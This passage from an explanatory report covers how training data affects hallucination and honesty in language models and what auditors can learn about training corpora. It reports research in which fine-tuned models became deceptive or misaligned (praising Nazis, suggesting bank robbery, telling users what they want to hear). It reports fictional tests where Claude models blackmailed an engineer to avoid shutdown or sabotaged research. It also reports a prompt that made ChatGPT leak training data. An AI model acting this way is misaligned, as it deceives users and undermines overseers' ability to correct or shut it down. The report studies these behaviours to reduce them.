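Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 cuts the share of facts with more than ten copies from about a tenth to a hundredth, and more facts appear only once in the sample. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the models' hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a hallucination rate below the monofact rate.

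Then they kept the monofact rate fixed and counted 312 of the 5,000 training statements twice. This made the models less well calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucination rate. Counting every statement twice had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

For the second set of experiments, the researchers generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They fine-tuned four older language models on samples with monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. In the main test, the monofact rate was about 28%. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times.

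The hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest model, fell by about 40%, and its miscalibration rose. Its accuracy when asked for a particular person's details stayed roughly the same as before the repetition began, so Miao and Kearns describe the method as not harming accuracy. But a model that continued normal training kept getting slightly more accurate, so the model trained with repetition missed a small gain.

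The benefit was smaller for the two GPT-2 models. They have the single-part design that most chatbots use, while T5 models have separate parts for reading and writing. In GPT-2, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, and repetition late in training increased it. Doing both had almost no effect on any of the four models. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot's developer could expect. These were also fine-tuning experiments, in which unfamiliar facts can themselves encourage hallucination, and nobody has shown the same effect in the pretraining of a large model.

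Miao and Kearns think the method works by concentrating probability on facts that the model has learned well, so that it less often generates statements in areas where true and false ones are hard to distinguish. If so, some of the improvement comes from the model saying less about other facts. A user who asks about an obscure person gains little from a model that tends to talk about famous people instead. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often, and that too much repetition could make it worse at tasks that depend on general rules, such as arithmetic.

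### What this means for deduplication

These experiments suggest that deduplication involves a trade-off between calibration and invented facts. Developers remove copies so that models learn general patterns instead of reciting particular texts. But when only one copy of a widely republished story is left, every fact that appears nowhere else becomes a monofact, meaning the training data mentions it only once. Leaving copies in may reduce invention, but it makes the model overconfident about whatever people happened to copy.

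However, the Good–Turing estimate assumes that each statement is an independent draw, and a copy isn't one. If a developer copies the 2,000 rare statements in the earlier example, the count of monofacts drops to zero, but just as many facts remain outside the corpus. Any reduction in hallucination must therefore come from the miscalibration that the copies cause. Three articles by different reporters are closer to independent draws, and deduplication keeps them if their wording differs enough. A developer could remove mechanical copies, keep separately written accounts, and count how many facts still have only one source.

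Deliberately repeating text is safe only if somebody has checked it, because Krestnikov's models did not favor the truth over a consistent error. A developer who repeated a random 5% of a web corpus would reinforce the mistakes in that sample along with the facts.

### Invention and discovery

Miscalibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that what matters in Kalai and Vempala's setting is how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. A model can't hallucinate in this setting without innovating, because everything in the corpus is true. In the other direction, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

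$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of statements outside the corpus. If $K$ is a ten-thousandth of $|U|$, then with 99% probability at least 99% of what the model innovates is false. A badly calibrated model gets no exemption, and repetition helps only if it makes the model say fewer new things.

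Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't loosen as the corpus grows, unlike one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that uses weaker assumptions. A larger corpus can still help by leaving out fewer facts, but it doesn't make a model's new statements more reliable. When Das and Srivastava repeated the film experiment, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. In a second test, simple models wrote customer reviews, and people and language models judged whether each text could be a review. The two rates again rose and fell together, although these judgments have little to do with factual truth.

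In science, some new statements are much more likely to be true than others, so treating them all as equally doubtful is too harsh. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. If a share $\gamma$ of the probability a model gives to the frontier falls on true statements, the model makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for each frontier hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination if $\gamma$ is one half, and one per nine hallucinations if $\gamma$ is one tenth. Under the paper's assumptions, the monofact rate sets both an upper and a lower bound on discoveries, so rare facts contribute to discoveries as well as hallucinations.

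In their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. They counted a discovery when a model produced one of these formulas exactly. They defined a monofact as a combination of elements that occurs once in the training set, and varied the share of training examples that were monofacts from 0% to 100%. Discoveries rose steadily with that share, both in this experiment and in one where models proposed changes to DNA sequences. Hallucinations also rose on unseen materials from the November 2024 copy.

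To check whether diversity explained the result, the researchers held the number of element combinations at 5,000 in sets of 10,000 examples and varied only how many occurred once. Discoveries still increased with the number of these monofacts. Diversity fell in this test by the effective-number measure used for topics, from 5,000 to about 3,400 combinations, because the remaining examples were concentrated in fewer combinations. That makes diversity an even less likely explanation. But training for three or five passes instead of one removed the benefit of monofacts. The models trained on the most monofacts became less well calibrated and made fewer discoveries than after a single pass.

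Whether a corpus should contain many one-off facts therefore depends on its use. Some false candidates are acceptable from a research tool whose proposals a laboratory will test, but a chatbot's answers about medicine doses get no such check.

### Being right and covering everything

A conflict between avoiding false statements and covering a subject also appears in a theory that involves no probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), an opponent picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list that may be infinite. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, and eventually reveals every one. After each, an algorithm must produce a new string from the same language, without being told whether it succeeded. The algorithm wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

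Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that, for many lists, it is impossible to work out which language the opponent picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a cautious algorithm can nevertheless always produce valid new strings. Suppose the revealed numbers are 8, 16 and 24, and the language could be all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 or the multiples of 8. Further multiples of 8 are safe in every case. If the language is really the even numbers, the algorithm is never wrong while it sticks to multiples of 8, but it leaves out three-quarters of the language. An algorithm that guessed "all whole numbers" would cover every even number but often be wrong.

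Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity and breadth, and later work shows that it extends beyond their algorithm. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for any list from which the language can't be identified, no algorithm in a large class can eventually be both fully valid and fully broad. The conflict is milder if the algorithm has to cover only part of the language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that it can then stay valid while covering a positive fraction. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also allows a fixed rate of errors, and finds that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some list permits exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It is still an open question when a higher error rate can allow more breadth.

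These theorems concern the worst case, in which an opponent may choose the most misleading order of examples, so they don't predict how often a model trained on web text will be wrong. They help explain why choosing better text may not be enough, since the algorithm sees only valid examples and gets no corrections. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) leaves open what further information would allow a generator to be both valid and broad. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's statements could reduce hallucination even if the model keeps saying new things. Pretraining text contains some corrections of other people's mistakes, but a model gets feedback on its own statements mainly during fine-tuning.

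## What kind of examples teach a model to be honest?

Developers use far fewer examples in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so they could in principle check every one. Checking whether the examples are true is not enough, because true examples can make a model less truthful. A few hundred false examples can also change its behaviour on subjects that they never mention.

### True facts that the model doesn't know

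Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects it. They first checked which facts PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers, and collected 17 answers per set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown.

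They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with correct answers. The sets were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts slowly. After five to ten passes over the data, when its accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, which had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had dropped. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with a regression:

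$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

Before fine-tuning, the model reliably answered some of the test questions correctly. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, it got only 55.8% of these right. Training on unknown facts also harmed answers to other kinds of question, so examples about where places are could lead to mistakes about who founded a company. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time worked better than training on facts that it always got right, with an overall accuracy of 43.6% compared with 40.5%.

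*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in newer Qwen and Llama models. In the main example, accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers left the new facts out.

They reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation. This method keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises the model for moving away from it:

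$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the examples} + \lambda \times \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}).$$

The last term measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary set of example conversations, the drop from the peak without self-distillation was smaller, at 7.4 points, and self-distillation cut it to 1.7.

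Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the model learning a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the models, so such a habit should have done similar harm in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. New facts therefore seem to overwrite old facts about things with similar names.

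This is good evidence about forgetting, but the test covered only questions that the models could answer before training, and a habit of guessing would matter most on questions they couldn't answer. The results are also better evidence about truthfulness than about honesty, since a model that consistently places Milan in Greece is wrong but not lying.

### Wrong answers that spread

Wrong examples can affect honesty more directly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although its new training data contained only code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated subjects "emergent misalignment".

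Training on ordinary bad advice has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers stayed aligned, but those fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors did slightly more harm on average than obvious ones, and they are harder for developers to find.

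Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes the wrong answers easier to predict, but the model also picks up that character's other habits. As evidence, they found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

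Wrong examples can also lower scores on tests of honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct or incorrect answers and ran three parts of MASK, a test that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. On the part about reporting inconvenient facts, honesty was 56.9% after training on correct maths and 34.3% after training on wrong maths, compared with 55.1% and 38.0% for medical answers. However, wrong maths made the model more honest when a prompt asked for disinformation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that fine-tuning a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice reduced its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's activations then raised honesty to 79.4%, so the fine-tuning hadn't destroyed the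 model's ability to answer honestly.

#### How many bad examples does it take?

Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code was bad. Hu and colleagues report a much lower threshold for dishonesty. They mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary conversations and compared the models' honesty before and after fine-tuning. With 1% wrong answers, honesty on MASK's inconvenient facts fell by 25% in one model and 8% in another. But on a separate test of deception, Llama-3.1-8B got clearly worse only with about 30% wrong answers, and it did better with 5% than with none. That test has about 180 cases, so small differences mean little.

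Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers test for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, honest conversations. When they asked it ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even with 90% insecure code. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code examples, the rate rose to 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and they still found some misalignment with 5%. The good examples had made the misalignment harder to detect with the usual tests but had not removed it.

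Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code, but they tested it with ordinary questions. Their result is less reassuring because in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, misalignment still appeared in answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 good conversations.

The choice of bad examples matters as well as their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's contribution by comparing how it changed the model's parameters with how misaligned answers would change them.

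| Examples used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All | about 45% |
| All but a random fifth | about 45% |
| All but the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| All but the least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Training on 5% of the examples, or about 300, was enough to match the full set. The rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose. A classifier that rates how harmful a text is could identify some of the influential examples, but usually less well than the influence estimates did. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another. An auditor who counts errors will therefore get only a rough idea of the harm those errors could do.

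#### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o did 23.1 points worse on a test of deception and 19.5 points worse on TruthfulQA. But only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment appeared late, when the models had learned most of the coding task. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it occurred, and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

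The size threshold probably applies to insecure code rather than to wrong answers in general. Paulo and colleagues made models as small as a billion parameters misaligned by training them on bad advice, and Wang and colleagues found that every set of bad advice did more harm than insecure code. Early stopping looks more widely useful, since it also limits the harm from unfamiliar facts. But Schreiber and Goldstein found it less reliable for medical training, where it avoided untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

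Most of these studies use one overall misalignment rate, which may be a poor measure of honesty. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across eight models and 13 sets of training data, they found models with nearly the same overall rate but very different mixtures of behaviour. One fine-tuned model might lie more while another becomes abusive, and a developer would use different examples to fix each.

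### What ratings reward

Preference data can teach a model to be dishonest even if none of the answers are deliberately wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined existing ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and selecting the answers that reward models scored highest sometimes made the output less truthful.

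Raters can also favour an assertive tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. This supports DeVilling's argument that ratings teach models to bluff and may help explain why preference training tends to make models overconfident.

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when some users reward bad answers. They had GPT-4o mini play people talking to an AI therapist, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wants to start drinking again. Some of the simulated users were "biased", meaning their thinking was unhealthy or unethical. Each user rated their conversation, and the researchers fine-tuned the therapist, Llama-3.1-8B, on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations.

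| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 27.9% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 27.9% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 37.2% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the result for 10%, but the increase in deception there was about five of roughly 180 test cases, and the rate was lower at 20%. The overall trend is more convincing, and it suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to honesty if many users want approval for a bad idea. However, the users were language models following instructions, and nobody knows what share of real users would behave like them.

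Besides having accuracy rated separately, a developer could reduce the problem by hiding the user's opinion from the raters.

### Advice, principles and stories about AI

The examples so far teach bad behaviour by accident, but a developer could also teach good behaviour by writing examples of a model resisting temptation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic after finding that Claude models sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

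Across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of example.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, and the AI explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
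| More of these examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the reasons, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the examples to think carefully, act openly and avoid deception, then deleted these instructions before training. The advice examples had little in common with the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on test-like situations is also risky because it can remove the misbehaviour that the developer is measuring without fixing the wider problem.

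Most of the benefit seems to come from the quality of the answers and their reasoning, rather than from how much the examples differ from the test. The researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, much higher than with test-like examples that gave reasons. Using examples that differ from the test still gives some assurance that the model has learned more than how to pass it.

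Selecting examples with Anthropic's reward model worked worse than having a language model check that the AI behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model's ratings of conduct were inaccurate in these situations. A reward model can be useful for rating ordinary conversations but unreliable for selecting examples for a new kind of task.

More varied training data also helped in reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of simple conversations. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions, but kept the users' requests the same. The tools were of no use for these requests, but the model still improved faster on the tests.

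#### Text about how AI systems behave

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. The pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which AI systems turn on people. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if the safety training applied only to a character called Claude.

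They therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. A large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* found supporting evidence at an earlier stage of training, where more text about well-behaved AI made models behave better and more text about misbehaving AI made them behave worse.

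When the researchers turned documents about the constitution into questions and answers, the model learned the facts less well and made more things up. They suggest that training a model to answer questions about facts it doesn't know may teach it that the assistant invents things. Gekhman and colleagues explain the harm from unfamiliar facts in a similar way. A developer could avoid the risk by putting new facts in documents and using conversations to practise familiar ones.

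In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the activations that cause emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. A novel with a murderous robot is probably less dangerous in a corpus than a conversation in which the assistant gives the robot's answers. Kutasov and colleagues' documents may have had more effect than these web documents because many were about Claude itself and described its character consistently.

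In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that work on Claude's character may affect only a narrow range of situations. This fits the weak results from test-like examples, and is a reason not to assume that the advice examples will work as well in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models, and say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also measured blackmail and sabotage more than everyday honesty, so it remains to be shown that training on advice about dilemmas makes a model more willing to admit when it doesn't know something.

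### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Telling a model to admit uncertainty has little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on questions about maths, medicine and science. The models were told that they could decline to answer, and that a right answer would earn one point while a wrong answer would lose up to 100. With the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, but often got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

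One way to teach a model to be honest is to relabel the examples it doesn't know the answers to. Gekhman and colleagues took a set of facts, half of them unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Longer training also no longer made it less accurate.

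Mohamadi and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, in a method they call reinforced hesitation. It applies the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $\lambda = 10$ it is 91%.

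Both methods make the model decline some questions that it would have answered correctly. The share of all questions answered correctly shows how many.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, usual answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Gekhman and colleagues, relabelled | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Reinforced hesitation on maths, $\lambda = 0$ | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
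| Reinforced hesitation on maths, $\lambda = 1$ | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| Reinforced hesitation on maths, $\lambda = 10$ | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Relabelling lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it prevented, as did reinforced hesitation with a penalty of 1. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each additional wrong one it prevented. That trade-off might be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for homework.

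On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model decline every question. A developer who measures only wrong answers would miss this, so a test of abstention should include questions that the model is known to answer correctly.

A developer can avoid choosing one threshold in advance by training the model to estimate its confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduces HonestyBench, a collection of more than 560,000 training questions, for this purpose. For each question, a model gives its most likely answer and 20 sampled ones. If 16 of the 20 agree with the most likely answer and 12 are correct, the question gets a confidence label of 0.8 and an accuracy label of 0.6.

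The confidence labels are easy to produce because they don't require knowing the correct answers. Ni and colleagues first trained an added component to predict these labels, then used accuracy labels to correct its predictions. With accuracy labels for only 1,000 questions, they got about 98% of the performance they got with accuracy labels for every question. The correction is necessary because a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital gets a confidence label of 1 but an accuracy label of 0.

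This method produces a score before the model answers and does not change the answer. It causes no needless refusals until somebody sets a threshold for refusing, and a hospital could set a different threshold from a quiz app. But users benefit only if the developer shows them the score or acts on it.

### How these properties fit the agencies' dimensions

Statistical agencies have a dimension for some of these properties, but none for whether the facts are familiar to the model.

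| Property of the examples | Nearest agency dimension | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | None | The same example can be familiar to one model and new to another |
| Correctness | Accuracy | Good, but errors differ greatly in influence |
| What ratings reward | Accuracy, as measurement error, and objectivity | Good, if the developer states what a rating should measure |
| Breadth | Relevance | Poor, since agencies don't treat variety as a goal |
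| Reasons | Interpretability, in the Canadian list | Loose, since agencies explain data to users, while here the explanation is part of the data |

Coherence, which agencies use to check whether new data agree with related data, doesn't measure familiarity, because a true fact can agree with everything in the pretraining corpus and still be new to the model. The accuracy of "I don't know" as a training answer also depends on the model. It may be accurate for a small model and false for a larger one, so an auditor can't judge it without testing the model that will learn from it.

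## What can an auditor find out about a training corpus?

Anyone who can query a model can test its answers, but few people outside the developer can see its training corpus. How much an auditor can find out about the corpus depends mainly on whether the developer provides a public summary, a sample or search tool, or the whole corpus with the code that processed it.

### What each level of access allows

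A summary of a training corpus usually lists the kinds of source, the languages and the period of collection. An auditor can use it to spot an obvious mismatch between the corpus and the model's purpose, for example if the model is meant for Welsh schools and the summary doesn't mention Welsh. But with only the summary, the auditor can't check whether it is correct or estimate how much of the text in the corpus is true.

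An auditor can estimate what a corpus contains by checking a random sample. If 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen statements are false, the share in the whole corpus is probably between 8% and 12%, however large the corpus is. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer could pick documents that make the corpus look good. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare text. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language makes up 0.0009% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, so an auditor would have to read about 110,000 documents to expect one example. A search tool can find rare text much faster, but only if the auditor thinks to look for it.

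Some measurements need both a random sample and a search of the full corpus. An auditor can't measure the monofact rate from a sample alone, because a fact that appears twice in the corpus will nearly always appear at most once in a 1% sample. But the auditor can draw statements at random and search the full corpus for the fact in each one. The share of statements whose fact appears nowhere else estimates the monofact rate, though it will be too high if the search misses paraphrases.

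An auditor who also has the processing code and the raw pages can rerun the filters and see what they remove. They can also change one step, train small models on both versions, and compare the models' honesty. This takes a lot of computing power, and the code is of little use if the developer has thrown the raw pages away.

### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish their training data, including the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues built an index called infini-gram (2024). It sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all copies of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are next to each other in the list. To count them, the program finds the two ends of that block by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about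 43 steps per end for 5 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace (2025), from the same institute, finds long, distinctive passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. An auditor who gets a false answer can check within seconds whether the corpus contains the same claim, though the search may miss it if the corpus words it differently. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it.

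Audits of open corpora have found faults that no summary would have revealed. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of the documents in the RedPajama corpus were duplicates. The findings about machine-translated patents in C4 and political text in Dolma 3 also depended on open data.

### Guessing from a closed model's behaviour

If the corpus is secret, an auditor can still try to make the model reproduce it. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually output passages from its training data. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage, that is good evidence that it trained on that text. The auditor learns almost nothing about the rest of the corpus, though, and a model that reproduces nothing may have been trained not to.

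Auditors can also use membership inference, which treats a document as likely training data if the model predicts its text unusually well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several such methods on Pythia models, whose training data is public, and in most settings the methods did little better than guessing. One reason is that common phrases are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on that document.

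A model's opinions and mistakes are even weaker evidence of what it was trained on, because fine-tuning can change them without changing the pretraining corpus. Different corpora can also be similar. Ceron and colleagues, for example, found similar political stances in the four pretraining corpora they studied.

### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what to include for every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers must name large public datasets, describe the languages covered, and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled,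 ranked by amount of content, although small companies can list fewer.

The template leaves out much of what an auditor needs. Developers don't have to report the mix of sources, so they can name Wikipedia and Common Crawl without revealing which supplied more text. They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The section on processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content but excludes selection meant to make the model more capable, such as quality filtering. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the broad ranges. Open Future had proposed exact figures for size and composition.

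In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Its only answer to whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model was a statement that the company follows the laws on personal information.

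More summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, the tracker in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could find none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Two of the three researchers behind the January study work there.

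| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the common faults in the summaries. As of August, no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so an auditor couldn't download and examine the same pages.

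These grades apply to the documents, not the corpora. Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model scored well, but the company says it used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also covers matters such as computing power and how people use the models. Its average score fell to 40 in 2025. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest score, 14. IBM scored 95, yet the lab couldn't find EU summaries for its Granite 4.1 and 4.2 models.

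California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve things that developers of generative AI must disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, and when the developer collected them. Unlike the EU template, it requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, which could reveal quality filters. But it requires only a "high-level summary", which it doesn't define, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were general descriptions, according to PYMNTS' *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

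Only one of these legal duties concerns data quality. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This is close to the statistical agencies' idea of fitness for use. An amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A general chatbot isn't usually high-risk in itself, but a company that builds a hiring tool on one may have to meet Article 10. It isn't clear how the company could vouch for a pretraining corpus it has never seen.

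| Rule | Accuracy | Diversity | Representativeness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary template | Not covered | Partly, through languages and types of content | Partly, through regional or demographic details if readily available | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Covered | Not named | Covered | Partly, through checks for harmful bias |
| California's law | Not covered, though developers must say why they cleaned the data | Partly, through sources and types of data | Not covered | Not covered |

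### Voluntary standards

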